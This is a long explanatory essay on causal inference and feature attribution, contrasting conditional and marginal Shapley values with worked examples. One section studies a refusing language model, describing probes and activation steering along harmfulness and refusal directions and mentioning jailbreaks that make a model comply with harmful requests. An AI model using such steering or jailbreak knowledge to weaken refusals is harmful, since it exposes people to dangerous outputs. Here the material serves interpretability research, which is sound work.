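# Causal methods in representation learning and the case for interventional feature attribution

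## Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

Researchers use feature attribution to identify which features of a model's input, or which quantities inside the model, account for its output. Representation learning is the study of those internal quantities and how a model turns pixels, words or measurements into numbers that make a task easier. In both fields, a researcher who calls a feature important may mean that it varies with the output, and so helps to predict it, or that changing the feature changes the output. A barometer reading is important to the weather only in the first sense. The vocabulary for distinguishing these meanings comes from causal inference, the study of what data can show about cause and effect, and especially from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

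### Causal models and confounding

A structural causal model describes a system as a set of variables with a rule for computing each of them. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it by four components. The first two are background variables, often called noise, whose values are set outside the model, and inner variables, whose values are set within it. The third is a set of assignment functions, one for each inner variable. Each function, v ← f(pa, u), computes the variable's value from its parents (the other inner variables that directly affect it) and its own share of the noise. The fourth is a probability distribution over the noise, which is the only source of randomness, so fixing the noise determines every other value. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its child.

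The running example is a drug that doctors prescribe selectively. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of these, 95% develop hypertension, and none of the other patients do. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and to 10% of those without. All resistant patients who take the drug survive, and all non-resistant patients who take it die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of non-resistant patients survive.

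In the graph, resistance affects hypertension, hypertension affects whether a patient takes the drug, and the drug affects survival. Resistance also affects survival directly, so it is a common cause of treatment and survival. Confounding is the association that a common cause creates between two variables, on top of any effect one has on the other. Here it is strong enough to reverse the apparent direction of the drug's effect. In the hospital's records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not.

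Pearl uses the do-operator to express what the drug does. The notation do(X = x) means that somebody sets X to x from outside. In the model, this replaces the assignment function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and the noise unchanged. 25% survive if everybody gets the drug, compared with 40% if nobody does. The drug therefore lowers survival by 15 percentage points, although it had seemed to raise it by 42.

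The arithmetic shows where the gap comes from. Write X for the drug, R for resistance and Y for survival (1 or 0, so that its expected value E[Y] is the survival rate):

E[Y | X = x] = Σ_r E[Y | X = x, R = r] · P(R = r | X = x)

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_r E[Y | X = x, R = r] · P(R = r)

The survival rates inside the sums are the same in both lines, and only the weights differ. For treated patients, the first line gives 1 × 0.74 + 0 × 0.26, because 74% of the people who take the drug when no one intervenes are resistant. The second gives 1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.75, because the intervention cuts the arrow from hypertension to the prescription, so taking the drug is no longer evidence of resistance.

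An analyst who trusted this graph could calculate the second line from the hospital's records alone, by comparing patients with the same hypertension status and then averaging over the whole population. This method relies on the graph being correct, which the records alone can't confirm.

### Three levels of question

Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Associational questions are about what we can infer about Y from seeing X. Interventional questions are about what Y would do if somebody set X. Counterfactual questions are about a case that has already happened: X was x′ and Y was y′, and we want to know what Y would have been had X been x. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the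 reverse does not hold.

A trial cannot show whether the drug would have saved the patients who went without it and died, since nobody can bring them back and treat them. A fully specified model can be used to work this out in three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the noise from what happened, which here means inferring that about 2% of the patients who went untreated and died were resistant. Action sets the drug to "taken". Prediction runs the model forward with the inferred noise held fixed. Since the drug saves exactly the resistant patients, about 2% would have lived. The figure under the same intervention was 25% for the whole population, which includes everyone and not just the patients who went untreated and died.

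Evidence at one level does not by itself settle questions at the next. Bareinboim and colleagues demonstrate this for the step from observing to intervening, using two models that each involve two fair coins. In the first model, one coin decides whether a patient gets a treatment and the other decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the second, patients get the treatment when the coins match, and recover when the first coin lands heads. A treated patient would also recover if the first coin landed tails and the second heads, but this never happens in the observed data because patients whose coins don't match aren't treated. Both models therefore produce identical records, with a quarter of the patients in each combination of treatment and recovery. If everyone were given the treatment, half would recover under the first model and three quarters under the second.

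*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states the general result that, without assumptions, observational data never determine all the interventional facts. For almost all causal models, interventional facts also fail to determine all the counterfactual ones. One exception is a system whose mechanisms are fully known, since the counterfactuals can then be computed directly. In his short note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, Pearl says that counterfactual expressions can be computed only from the functional equations or their properties. Those equations are rarely available in medicine, but a trained neural network includes all of them.

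### A language model that refuses

A neural network computes its output layer by layer, and an activation is the vector of numbers it computes at a given layer and position for a given input. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, spell out how this fits the definition of a causal model. The input plays the part of the background variables, the activations and outputs are the inner variables, and the network's own arithmetic supplies the assignment functions. To intervene is to overwrite an activation and let the rest of the computation run. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, treats simple feedforward networks in the same way and notes that the resulting model is deterministic. (A language model that samples its words adds random draws at the end.)

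So researchers know the wiring but not which quantities in it are worth naming. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "internal feature" in a geometric sense, to mean a direction or subspace of activation space, which may or may not mean anything to a person. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that a researcher assumes to generate or summarise what is observed, such as "the model's recognition that this request is harmful". Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 1*, explains that those who study a network's circuits have the graph and look for the mechanism, while those who study latent variables must first find the variables.

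An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a question. It is identifiable if the data and assumptions determine it uniquely, up to stated, harmless ambiguities such as the order or scale of the variables. Explanations that fit the evidence equally well form an equivalence class. Song gives rotation as an example. If an activation is the product WA, where W is a set of feature directions and A is their strengths, then (WR)(R⁻¹A) is the same activation for any rotation R. Two researchers could name different directions, and they could not tell from the activations alone who was right.

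Joshi and colleagues illustrate the three levels with a model that refuses harmful requests. At the first level, a researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused them and trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict the label from the activations at some layer. If the probe succeeds, refusal can be decoded from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, or that anything later in the network uses the information, because an earlier quantity could cause both the activation and the refusal.

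A probe that predicts refusal may be detecting harmfulness instead. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token (word fragment) of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even for harmful requests that the model went on to answer. At the last token of the full prompt, after the formatting that follows the instruction, they clustered by whether the model refused. On everyday prompts, where harm and refusal mostly coincide, a probe at the earlier point should predict refusal well. It should do worse on the cases a safety team cares about, successful jailbreaks, in which a prompt gets the model to comply with a harmful request.

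At the second level, the researcher changes the activation and compares refusal rates. A difference is causal evidence that intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't establish that this place is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks. In Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments, adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal counts alone would have given no reason to distinguish the two directions.

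To separate them, the team appended a question to each harmless instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction turned "No" into "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left "No" in place. The first result is stronger evidence, because a direction that merely promoted refusing words would be unlikely to produce "Certainly". The second is weaker because the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of "No", as the team confirmed in the comments on their forum post, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. An unchanged "No" might mean that the model still classed the request as harmless, but it could equally mean that the refusal direction makes words like "No" more likely whatever the question.

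An intervention that shows no effect can also mislead. When McGrath and colleagues disabled one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model, a later layer often made up for part of the lost contribution. So if a model still refuses after a component is removed, that component may nonetheless have been producing the refusal when the model ran normally.

The third level concerns a single prompt. For example, after a jailbreak succeeds, a researcher might ask what change to the activation would have made the model refuse. The answer applies only to that pass through the network. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, does not reach this level because it carries out the action step but lacks the structural model needed for abduction and prediction.

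Whether the objection holds depends on which variable the question is about. If it is the raw activation, the objection seems too strong. The prompt and the weights fix everything upstream, so nothing is left to infer by abduction, and rerunning the prompt with the activation overwritten (and any random draws held fixed) gives the exact counterfactual output. If the question is what the model would have done had it registered the request as harmful, the objection holds, because the weights do not specify which change in the activation corresponds to registering harm, or what else should change with it.

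Researchers often fail to distinguish these levels in published claims. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods supported. They assigned levels partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use without causal intent, so the figure is a better measure of loose wording than of error.

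### The world and the model

Explaining a trained model involves two causal systems, the model and the part of the world it makes predictions about, and their causal relationships can differ. Illness causes fever in a patient, but in a diagnostic program the temperature entered causes the prediction of illness. Entering a lower temperature may lower the predicted risk of illness, but it does not affect the patient's health.

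*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes the world from the algorithm by giving each feature two symbols, one for its true value and one for the value the algorithm receives. The two are normally equal, but an experimenter can feed in a different value. To work out the effect on the output, the only causal fact the experimenter needs is that the inputs cause the output. How the true features affect one another in the world can stay unknown. McGrath and colleagues similarly caution that treating a language model as a causal model does not imply that it has learned the causes at work in its training data. Harmfulness, too, is both a property of requests that people can judge and a label that researchers give to a direction in activation space, and evidence about the direction is evidence about the model rather than about the requests.

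*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither observational nor interventional attribution is right in general, and that the choice should depend on the application. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) assigns interventional attribution to debugging and studying mechanisms, and observational attribution to measuring how well a feature predicts in the data as they occur.

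When a question conditions only on the prompt, the choice between observing, intervening and asking what would have happened makes no numerical difference. Nothing inside a language model lies upstream of the prompt, so no common cause inside the model can confound the prompt with the output. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) shows that the distributions at all three levels take the same form for such questions, although they still mean different things. Difficulty arises when the question is about one input feature among several, because the analyst must then decide what values the others take.

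## Two ways to drop an input feature from a prediction

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a 30% risk of default, while the average applicant gets 12%. An attribution method divides the extra 18 points among her features: so much for her income, so much for her debts. A standard way of dividing them is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way for the members of a group to share what they earn together. Imagine that the members join one at a time in random order. Each member's share is the amount that their arrival adds to the group's earnings, averaged over all the possible orders:

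φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the full set of n members, v(S) is what the members of S would earn on their own, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. In a group of two, member 1 gets ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

Shapley proved that no other formula meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member who never adds anything gets nothing (the dummy condition), and the shares from two games combined are the sums of the shares from each. People often cite this proof to justify applying the formula to machine learning. But the proof starts from v, and a model doesn't come with a v. A group of workers can do a job with somebody missing, but a model with ten inputs can't run on seven numbers, so whoever explains the model has to decide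 what its output "when only the features in S are known" should mean. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that researchers made this decision in several incompatible ways and called all the results Shapley values.

The two main options both average the model's output over possible values of the missing features. Write f for the model, x for the applicant's features and X for the features of a person drawn at random from the data:

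Conditional rule: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Marginal rule: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Suppose S contains only the fact that the applicant is retired. Under the conditional rule, we average the output over retired people, most of whom are old. Under the marginal rule, we pick people at random, set each person's employment status to "retired" and average the outputs, including those for retired twenty-year-olds. We take all the missing features from the same person, so their relationships with one another are preserved and only their connection to S is lost. Shapley values from the conditional rule are called observational attributions, and those from the marginal rule are called interventional attributions. The two are equal if the features are independent.

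Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised Shapley values in machine learning in 2017 with a method and software package called SHAP. They defined v by the conditional rule, but conditional averages are hard to estimate because few people in any dataset match an applicant on six features at once. The software therefore treated the features as independent and used the marginal average as an approximation. Other researchers then looked for a better approximation to the conditional average. Janzing and colleagues argued that this was a step backwards because the marginal rule was already correct.

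### The causal argument for the marginal rule

Their argument treats the model as a small causal system in which the inputs cause the output. To find out what some of the inputs contribute, set them to the applicant's values from outside and let the other inputs vary as they usually do. Setting an input cuts its connection to the true feature it normally reports, and so also cuts its correlation with the other inputs. Those keep their ordinary joint distribution, which gives

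E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The right-hand side is the marginal rule. On this view, the conditional rule repeats the error of estimating a drug's effect directly from the hospital's records, because it weights the missing features' values by how common they are among people who happen to share the values x_S.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with two inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equal to each other. The model ignores x2: f(x1, x2) = x1. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is ½, which leaves ½ to divide. The two rules give these values of v:

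| Features kept | Conditional rule | Marginal rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

They differ only when x2 is kept and x1 is dropped. Anyone who observes that x2 is 1 can infer that x1 is 1 too, so the conditional average rises to 1. Setting x2 to 1 does nothing to x1, so the marginal average stays at ½. The formula for two features then gives:

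Conditional rule: φ1 = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼ and φ2 = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

Marginal rule: φ1 = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = ½ and φ2 = ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

The conditional rule gives half the credit to x2, an input that has no effect on the output. Janzing and colleagues explain why this doesn't violate the dummy condition, which Shapley values are supposed to satisfy. The condition applies to v, while the people who cite it care about f. Under the conditional rule, x2 adds to v even though it adds nothing to f.

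Sundararajan and Najmi had already run into the same problem with real data. They fitted a Lasso regression, a linear model whose training pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The fitted model used three of the ten features, but the conditional rule gave credit to the other seven as well. Sundararajan and Najmi warned that an auditor who had required a model to ignore a feature could see such a result and wrongly conclude that the model was using it.

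They also showed that the conditional rule can fail badly when an analyst estimates it directly from the data. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, conditioning on any single feature leaves only that patient, so every feature gets the same credit regardless of the model. A tiny amount of random noise in the data is enough to cause this. Analysts can average over similar patients instead of identical ones, but then the attributions depend on how similar the patients have to be.

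### What correlation does to a linear model

The contrast is easiest to see in a linear model, f(x) = b + Σ β_i x_i. Under the marginal rule, a missing feature contributes its coefficient times its mean, μ_i. When feature i arrives, that term changes from β_i μ_i to β_i x_i and nothing else moves. The change is the same in every order, so the average is simply

φ_i = β_i (x_i − μ_i)

The mean in this formula matters as much as the coefficient. If an applicant's income is average, its attribution is zero, however heavily the model weighs income. Sundararajan and Najmi count a related result as a defect, because in the model x1 + x2, two features with the same value can get different attributions if their means differ. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is correct, because an attribution should explain why the output differs from the average, and a value further from its mean explains more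 of that difference. Their reply seems right, but it means that the question includes a choice of comparison group. The same model will give different attributions if an applicant is compared with everyone who applied or only with those who got a loan.

Under the conditional rule, each arrival also changes the expected values of the features that are still missing. Take two features with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, and suppose that the expected value of each, given the other, is ρ times the other (as it is for normally distributed features). Working through the two possible orders gives

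φ_1 = β_1 x_1 + (ρ/2)(β_2 x_1 − β_1 x_2)

and the same for feature 2 with the subscripts swapped. The extra terms cancel in the sum, so correlation moves credit between the features without changing the total.

Hugh Chen, Joseph Janizek, Lundberg and Lee use a small simulation of this kind in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They explain the output of the model x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 at (1, 1, 1). With independent features, both rules give credits of 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.8, the formula above gives them credits of 2.4 and 2.6, and at a perfect correlation each would get 2.5.

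Other cases are harder to accept as descriptions of the model. A feature with a coefficient of zero gets ρβ_2x_1/2, so an input the model doesn't use can still get credit. If the coefficients are 1 and −3, the correlation is 0.8 and both features equal 1, then the first feature gets −0.6. This feature raises the output, because its coefficient is positive and its value is above average, yet its attribution under the conditional rule is negative. That number would badly mislead someone debugging the model. It makes more sense as a statement about evidence, because learning that this feature is high is a reason to expect the other one to be high, and therefore to expect a low output.

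Janzing and colleagues also compared the two rules numerically, using linear models of simulated data and of motion measurements from smartphones. They defined the correct attribution as β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is exactly what the marginal rule computes for a linear model. Apart from sampling error, this definition almost guaranteed that the marginal rule would come closer to the correct attribution, as it did, so the case for the rule rests on the causal argument.

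### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Chen and colleagues accept that argument when the aim is to explain a model and reject it when the aim is to learn about the data. They call interventional attribution "true to the model" and observational attribution "true to the data". They support the distinction with three experiments on linear models.

The first example is a real-world version of the unused input. The model predicts death within five years and was trained on data from 25,535 people in a US health survey. Its inputs were age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional attribution gave body mass index no credit. Observational attribution gave it some because it correlates with features the model does use, and the other features became relatively less important. So the observational credit for waist circumference depends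 partly on whether the analyst lists body mass index among the features to explain, even though the model is the same.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the disagreement over such cases as a debate about indirect influence. A function without the unused feature can return the same outputs, which suggests that the feature was never really an input. But a feature that helps to predict the inputs carries information about the output, which an auditor may want to know. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that no longer receives a sensitive characteristic but still depends on it implicitly through correlated features. Interventional attribution would give the characteristic a score of zero, while observational attribution could reveal this dependence. They concede that an auditor could also find it by checking the correlations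 directly. That is probably the better method, since it also identifies which inputs are proxies for the characteristic.

The second experiment concerns an applicant who wants to know what to change to get a loan. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each kind of attribution, set up to ten of them to their average values one at a time in ranked order, and recorded the predicted log odds of default after each step. (Log odds are the scale on which a logistic regression is linear.) The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

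This result also follows from the algebra. Setting feature i to its mean lowers the log odds by β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is the feature's interventional attribution, so no order lowers them faster than replacing the features with the largest attributions first. The experiment adds evidence that the gap is large on real loan data, but it measures only the model's prediction. Overwriting a number in the application does not make the applicant more likely to repay, and a real change to one feature may change others through causal relationships that neither rule includes.

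For the third experiment, the team chose a case in which the particular model doesn't matter. They took gene activity data for 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and picked 40 of the genes at random. They then simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus random noise. After fitting a Lasso model to the simulated responses, they ranked all the genes by the average size of their attributions, once using observational attributions and once using interventional ones. Both rankings found more of the 40 causal genes than a random ordering would, and the observational ranking found more than the interventional one at each position in the list.

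The difference arises because the Lasso drops inputs. When several genes are correlated, it tends to keep one and give the others a coefficient of zero. If it drops a causal gene and keeps a correlated one, interventional attribution correctly gives the causal gene zero, because the model doesn't use it. This doesn't help a biologist looking for causal genes. Observational attribution splits the credit between the two, so the causal gene gets some. It would also give credit to a gene that has no effect on the response but correlates with one that does. Observational attribution can therefore help biologists choose which genes to test in a laboratory, but they still need the test to find out whether a gene has an effect.

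Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with an Elastic Net, a linear model whose training spreads the coefficients across correlated inputs. Interventional attribution recovered more of the causal genes from this model than from the Lasso, and did about as well as observational attribution of the Lasso. The estimates needed for observational attribution had taken six hours to compute on a laptop, while the Elastic Net took seconds to tune and fit. This weakens the example as support for the conditional rule, since most of the trouble came from using a sparse model to find causal genes among correlated ones. Chen and colleagues themselves prefer interventional attribution for most uses of explainable AI, since people usually want an explanation of the model.

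### How researchers frame the choice now

In their 2026 taxonomy, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Rebecca Afriyie Sarpong and Daniel Commey treat the rule for missing features as one of five choices that define an attribution method. The other four are the reference input, the path some methods follow from that reference to the actual input, the distribution of any random perturbations, and the rule some methods use to pass credit back through a network's layers. They argue that a disagreement between two methods about a prediction is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. In their reporting checklist, they therefore ask researchers to state whether they used a conditional value function, a marginal one or something else. For tabular data, they recommend reporting interventional attributions by default and discussing conditional ones when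 the correlation is structural, such as when one column is a function of another.

Sarpong and Commey say that interventional Shapley values measure how the prediction would change if somebody forced a feature to its baseline value. This is exact for linear models but not in general. Their running example is the model x1 · x2 at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zero. Forcing either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, a change of 1, yet each feature's Shapley value is ½. This is because the Shapley formula averages the effect of restoring a feature when the other is present, which is 1, and when it is absent, which is 0. An interventional attribution is thus an average of the effects of many interventions, and when features interact it need not match the effect of any one of them.

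Software can make the choice without the user noticing. SHAP's documentation now cites Janzing and colleagues for its interventional option. Since version 0.47, the package has by default applied the marginal rule to tree-based models if the user supplies a background dataset. Otherwise it follows the branches of the trees and weights them by how many training examples went down each one, a rough form of conditioning. Two analysts could therefore run the same function on the same model and answer different questions because only one passed in a dataset.

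The conditional rule still has defenders. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, says that the choice is "not a settled matter" and that the two rules estimate different quantities. Gnasso considers the conditional rule the relevant one for asking which features carry information about a prediction in the data as they occur, and sees the marginal rule's reliance on unrealistic input combinations as a real drawback.

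Gnasso also adds a confidence interval for each feature's importance across a whole dataset, which the conditional rule had lacked. In a simulation with 500 samples, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 91% and 96% of the time, depending on the feature. However, the five features were independent, which is the only case where the choice of rule makes no difference. With correlated features, the intervals are only as good as the analyst's model of how the features depend on one another.

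It is less clear that the choice matters to the people who read the explanations. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, showed eight versions of the Shapley value to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate than the model's score alone. Conditional explanations raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, while the 11% rise for marginal explanations was too small to distinguish from chance. The participants were judging whether a case was risky, which is a question about the world rather than the model, so the study doesn't test whether interventional attributions help an engineer find a fault in a model.

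## What interventional attribution leaves unsettled for correlated inputs

The marginal rule breaks the dependence between the features an analyst keeps and the features she drops. If two features always occur together in the data, this produces inputs that are absent from the model's training data. If one feature causes the other, the rule removes the first feature's effect through the second, which may matter to the analyst. Researchers have proposed alternatives for both cases, but each requires extra assumptions.

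### Input combinations that never occur

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give an example from census records. To estimate a model's prediction given only that a person has never married, the marginal rule takes the other features from randomly chosen people and averages the model's outputs. A person chosen this way may have the family role "husband". Nobody in the data is both never married and a husband, so training did little to determine the model's output for that combination, but the average still includes it.

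Attributions can therefore depend on how a model behaves on combinations of values that never occur. In the last section's example, the two inputs are each 0 or 1 and always equal, so the models x1 and 11x1 − 10x2 give the same output everywhere in the data. At (1, 1), the marginal rule attributes ½ to x1 and 0 to x2 in the first model, but 5½ and −5 in the second. The conditional rule attributes ¼ to each input in both models, because it only uses combinations that occur.

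An engineer may well want the larger numbers. If a faulty sensor sends x1 = 1 with x2 = 0, the first model returns 1 and the second returns 11, so the marginal rule's attributions reflect a real difference between the models. But somebody who will only use the model on ordinary inputs could take 5½ and −5 as a sign of a conflict between two features, even though that conflict never affects a prediction. The attributions alone don't show how much of a score comes from impossible inputs. Researchers who overwrite activations inside a network face the same problem.

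On-manifold methods avoid such inputs (the manifold is the region of input space that the data occupy). In practice they apply the conditional rule, using a second model to estimate how the features depend on one another. Frye and colleagues suggest that this second model can either be trained to predict the conditional averages directly or be a generative model that fills in plausible values for the missing features. Errors in the second model become errors in the explanation of the model being explained. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left on-manifold and causal variants out of their study of fraud analysts because these need generative models or assumptions that fast production systems often can't accommodate.

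On-manifold methods, like the conditional rule, can also credit features that the model doesn't use, and they can hide which of two correlated features it does use. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on the census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Under the marginal rule, marital status mattered more to the network than family role. The two features are so closely correlated that their on-manifold values were equal, so an engineer could not have used those values to find out which feature the network relied on.

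### Features that cause one another

The marginal rule gives a feature credit only for its direct effect on the model's output. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object that this leaves out root causes, such as genetic markers, whose influence runs through other features. Their causal Shapley values use a different rule for missing features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

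Janzing and colleagues start from the same expression but apply the intervention to the model's inputs, where setting one input does not affect another. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the features in the world, where changing one feature can affect others.

Suppose X1 affects X2 through X2 = αX1 + noise, and the model's output is βX2, so the output does not depend directly on X1. Both features have a mean of zero. Let α = 1 and β = 2, and take a case where x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.5. The output is 3 and the average output is 0, which leaves a difference of 3 to divide between the two features. Setting X1 to 1 in the world raises the expected value of X2 to 1, and so raises the expected output to 2. Setting X2 has no effect on X1.

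| Features set | Marginal rule | Causal rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X1 only | 0 | 2 |
| X2 only | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

The marginal rule gives X1 nothing and X2 all 3. Averaging over both orders under the causal rule gives:

φ1 = ½(2 − 0) + ½(3 − 3) = 1 and φ2 = ½(3 − 0) + ½(3 − 2) = 2

A root-cause version allows only orders in which causes come before their effects. Here the only such order is X1, then X2, so φ1 = 2 − 0 = 2 and φ2 = 3 − 2 = 1.

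These results suit different questions. An engineer who wants to know which of the model's inputs affect its output needs (0, 3). The root-cause result, (2, 1), suits somebody following events as they happen. Once X1 was 1, the expected output was 2, and X2 then added 1 because it was half a unit higher than expected given X1. The symmetric result, (1, 2), is the average of two experiments, one in which somebody sets X1 first and another in which they set X2 first.

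Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October 2012 and 6,241 for a day in December. Both days were about 13°C. Marginal attributions were almost the same for the two predictions, with most of the credit going to temperature. Causal attributions also gave credit to the season, so they differed between the cool autumn day and the mild winter one. Heskes and colleagues consider the causal explanation more natural, and it may be for somebody thinking about the weather. But if a model used only temperature, it would treat the two days alike, and any difference between their explanations would reflect the climate rather than the model.

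Causal attributions also depend on facts that the data can't show. Suppose X2 causes X1 instead, or a hidden common cause affects both, and the correlation between them is the same as before. Both versions of the causal rule now give (0, 3), because setting X1 no longer affects X2. The conditional rule still gives (1, 2), since it uses only the data. An analyst who wants causal attributions therefore has to supply causal knowledge. According to the documentation for *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, users provide a partial causal ordering of the features. For causal Shapley values, they must also specify which groups of features have a hidden common cause. If the ordering is uncertain, an analyst can try several. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* describes a study of socioeconomic conditions and the spread of COVID-19 in which researchers considered three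 plausible partial graphs.

Frye and colleagues had introduced the root-cause ordering earlier. They combined it with the conditional rule and called the resulting scores asymmetric Shapley values. In their census model, they put age, sex, race and native country before all the other features. Sex scored fairly low under the ordinary on-manifold method but highest under the asymmetric one, because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. The high score therefore doesn't show that the network uses the sex column.

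The asymmetric method can be unstable, as Heskes and colleagues show with the XOR function, which returns 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent and the output is 1, each input gets ¼. If the analyst declares that X1 comes before X2, X1 gets 0 and X2 gets ½, even if X1 has no effect on X2.

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing credit among the arrows of the causal graph instead of among the features. Its method, DAG-SHAP, fixes the value that one variable passes to another along a single arrow without changing the other arrows. X2 can then respond to the actual value of X1 while the model still receives a random value for X1. The method adds the arrows one at a time, in every order in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. Each feature's score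 is the total credit of its outgoing arrows.

In the chain above, only one order is possible, and DAG-SHAP gives (2, 1), the same as the root-cause version. The two can differ when X1 also affects the output directly. In the XOR example with the zero-strength arrow, DAG-SHAP gives X1 a score of 1/6 and X2 1/3. X1 now gets some credit for its interaction with X2, because its direct arrow to the output can come last. The instability is smaller but remains, since adding the zero-strength arrow still moves the scores away from 1/4 each.

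Sun and colleagues list four properties that an attribution method should have and report that, of the eight methods they compare, only DAG-SHAP has all four. The list is open to dispute. Symmetric causal Shapley values fail the causality test because the method sometimes sets an effect without first setting its cause, but the do-operator exists to describe exactly that kind of intervention.

DAG-SHAP also needs a complete causal graph, which analysts rarely have. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this requirement by estimating the graph from data. Its algorithm generally finds an equivalence class of graphs rather than a single one, so the method averages the estimated effects over the class. It then scales each feature's score by the feature's estimated effect on the real outcome. A feature with no causal path to the outcome scores zero, even if the model relies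 on it heavily. That would be a serious flaw for an engineer checking whether an X-ray model uses a hospital's watermark, which would score zero because it doesn't cause disease.

### Associations that conditioning creates

The conditional rule can go wrong even when two features are independent of each other. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. The patient's glucose level is

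G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the grams of carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 grams, with a standard deviation of 25, and has nothing to do with who has diabetes.

Suppose the test shows a glucose level of 130. A doctor who doesn't know what the patient ate should put the probability of diabetes at about 18%. If the patient ate 40 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast, a healthy person's expected glucose level would be 101, so 130 is suspicious and the probability rises to about 87%. If the patient ate 80 grams, the expected level would be 117 and breakfast explains most of the reading, so the probability falls to about 1%.

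Shapley values computed from these probabilities add about 34 percentage points for the small breakfast and subtract about 8 for the large one. These values could easily mislead a reader into thinking that eating more carbohydrate protects people from diabetes. The association comes from conditioning on glucose, which is a collider, meaning a variable with two causes, here carbohydrate intake and diabetes. The causes may be independent in the population, but among people with the same glucose level, those who ate less are more likely to have diabetes.

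Martin and Haufe remove the false association by intervening on the context, meaning the other features an analyst takes into account when scoring a feature. They score feature X_j in the context S by

I_do(S)(X_j) = E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and then average over contexts with the usual Shapley weights. To score carbohydrate in the context of glucose, they set glucose to 130 from outside. This cuts the arrows into glucose from breakfast and diabetes, so the reading is no longer evidence about either. The probability of diabetes is then 15% after a breakfast of 40 grams and 15% after one of 80, and carbohydrate gets a score of zero.

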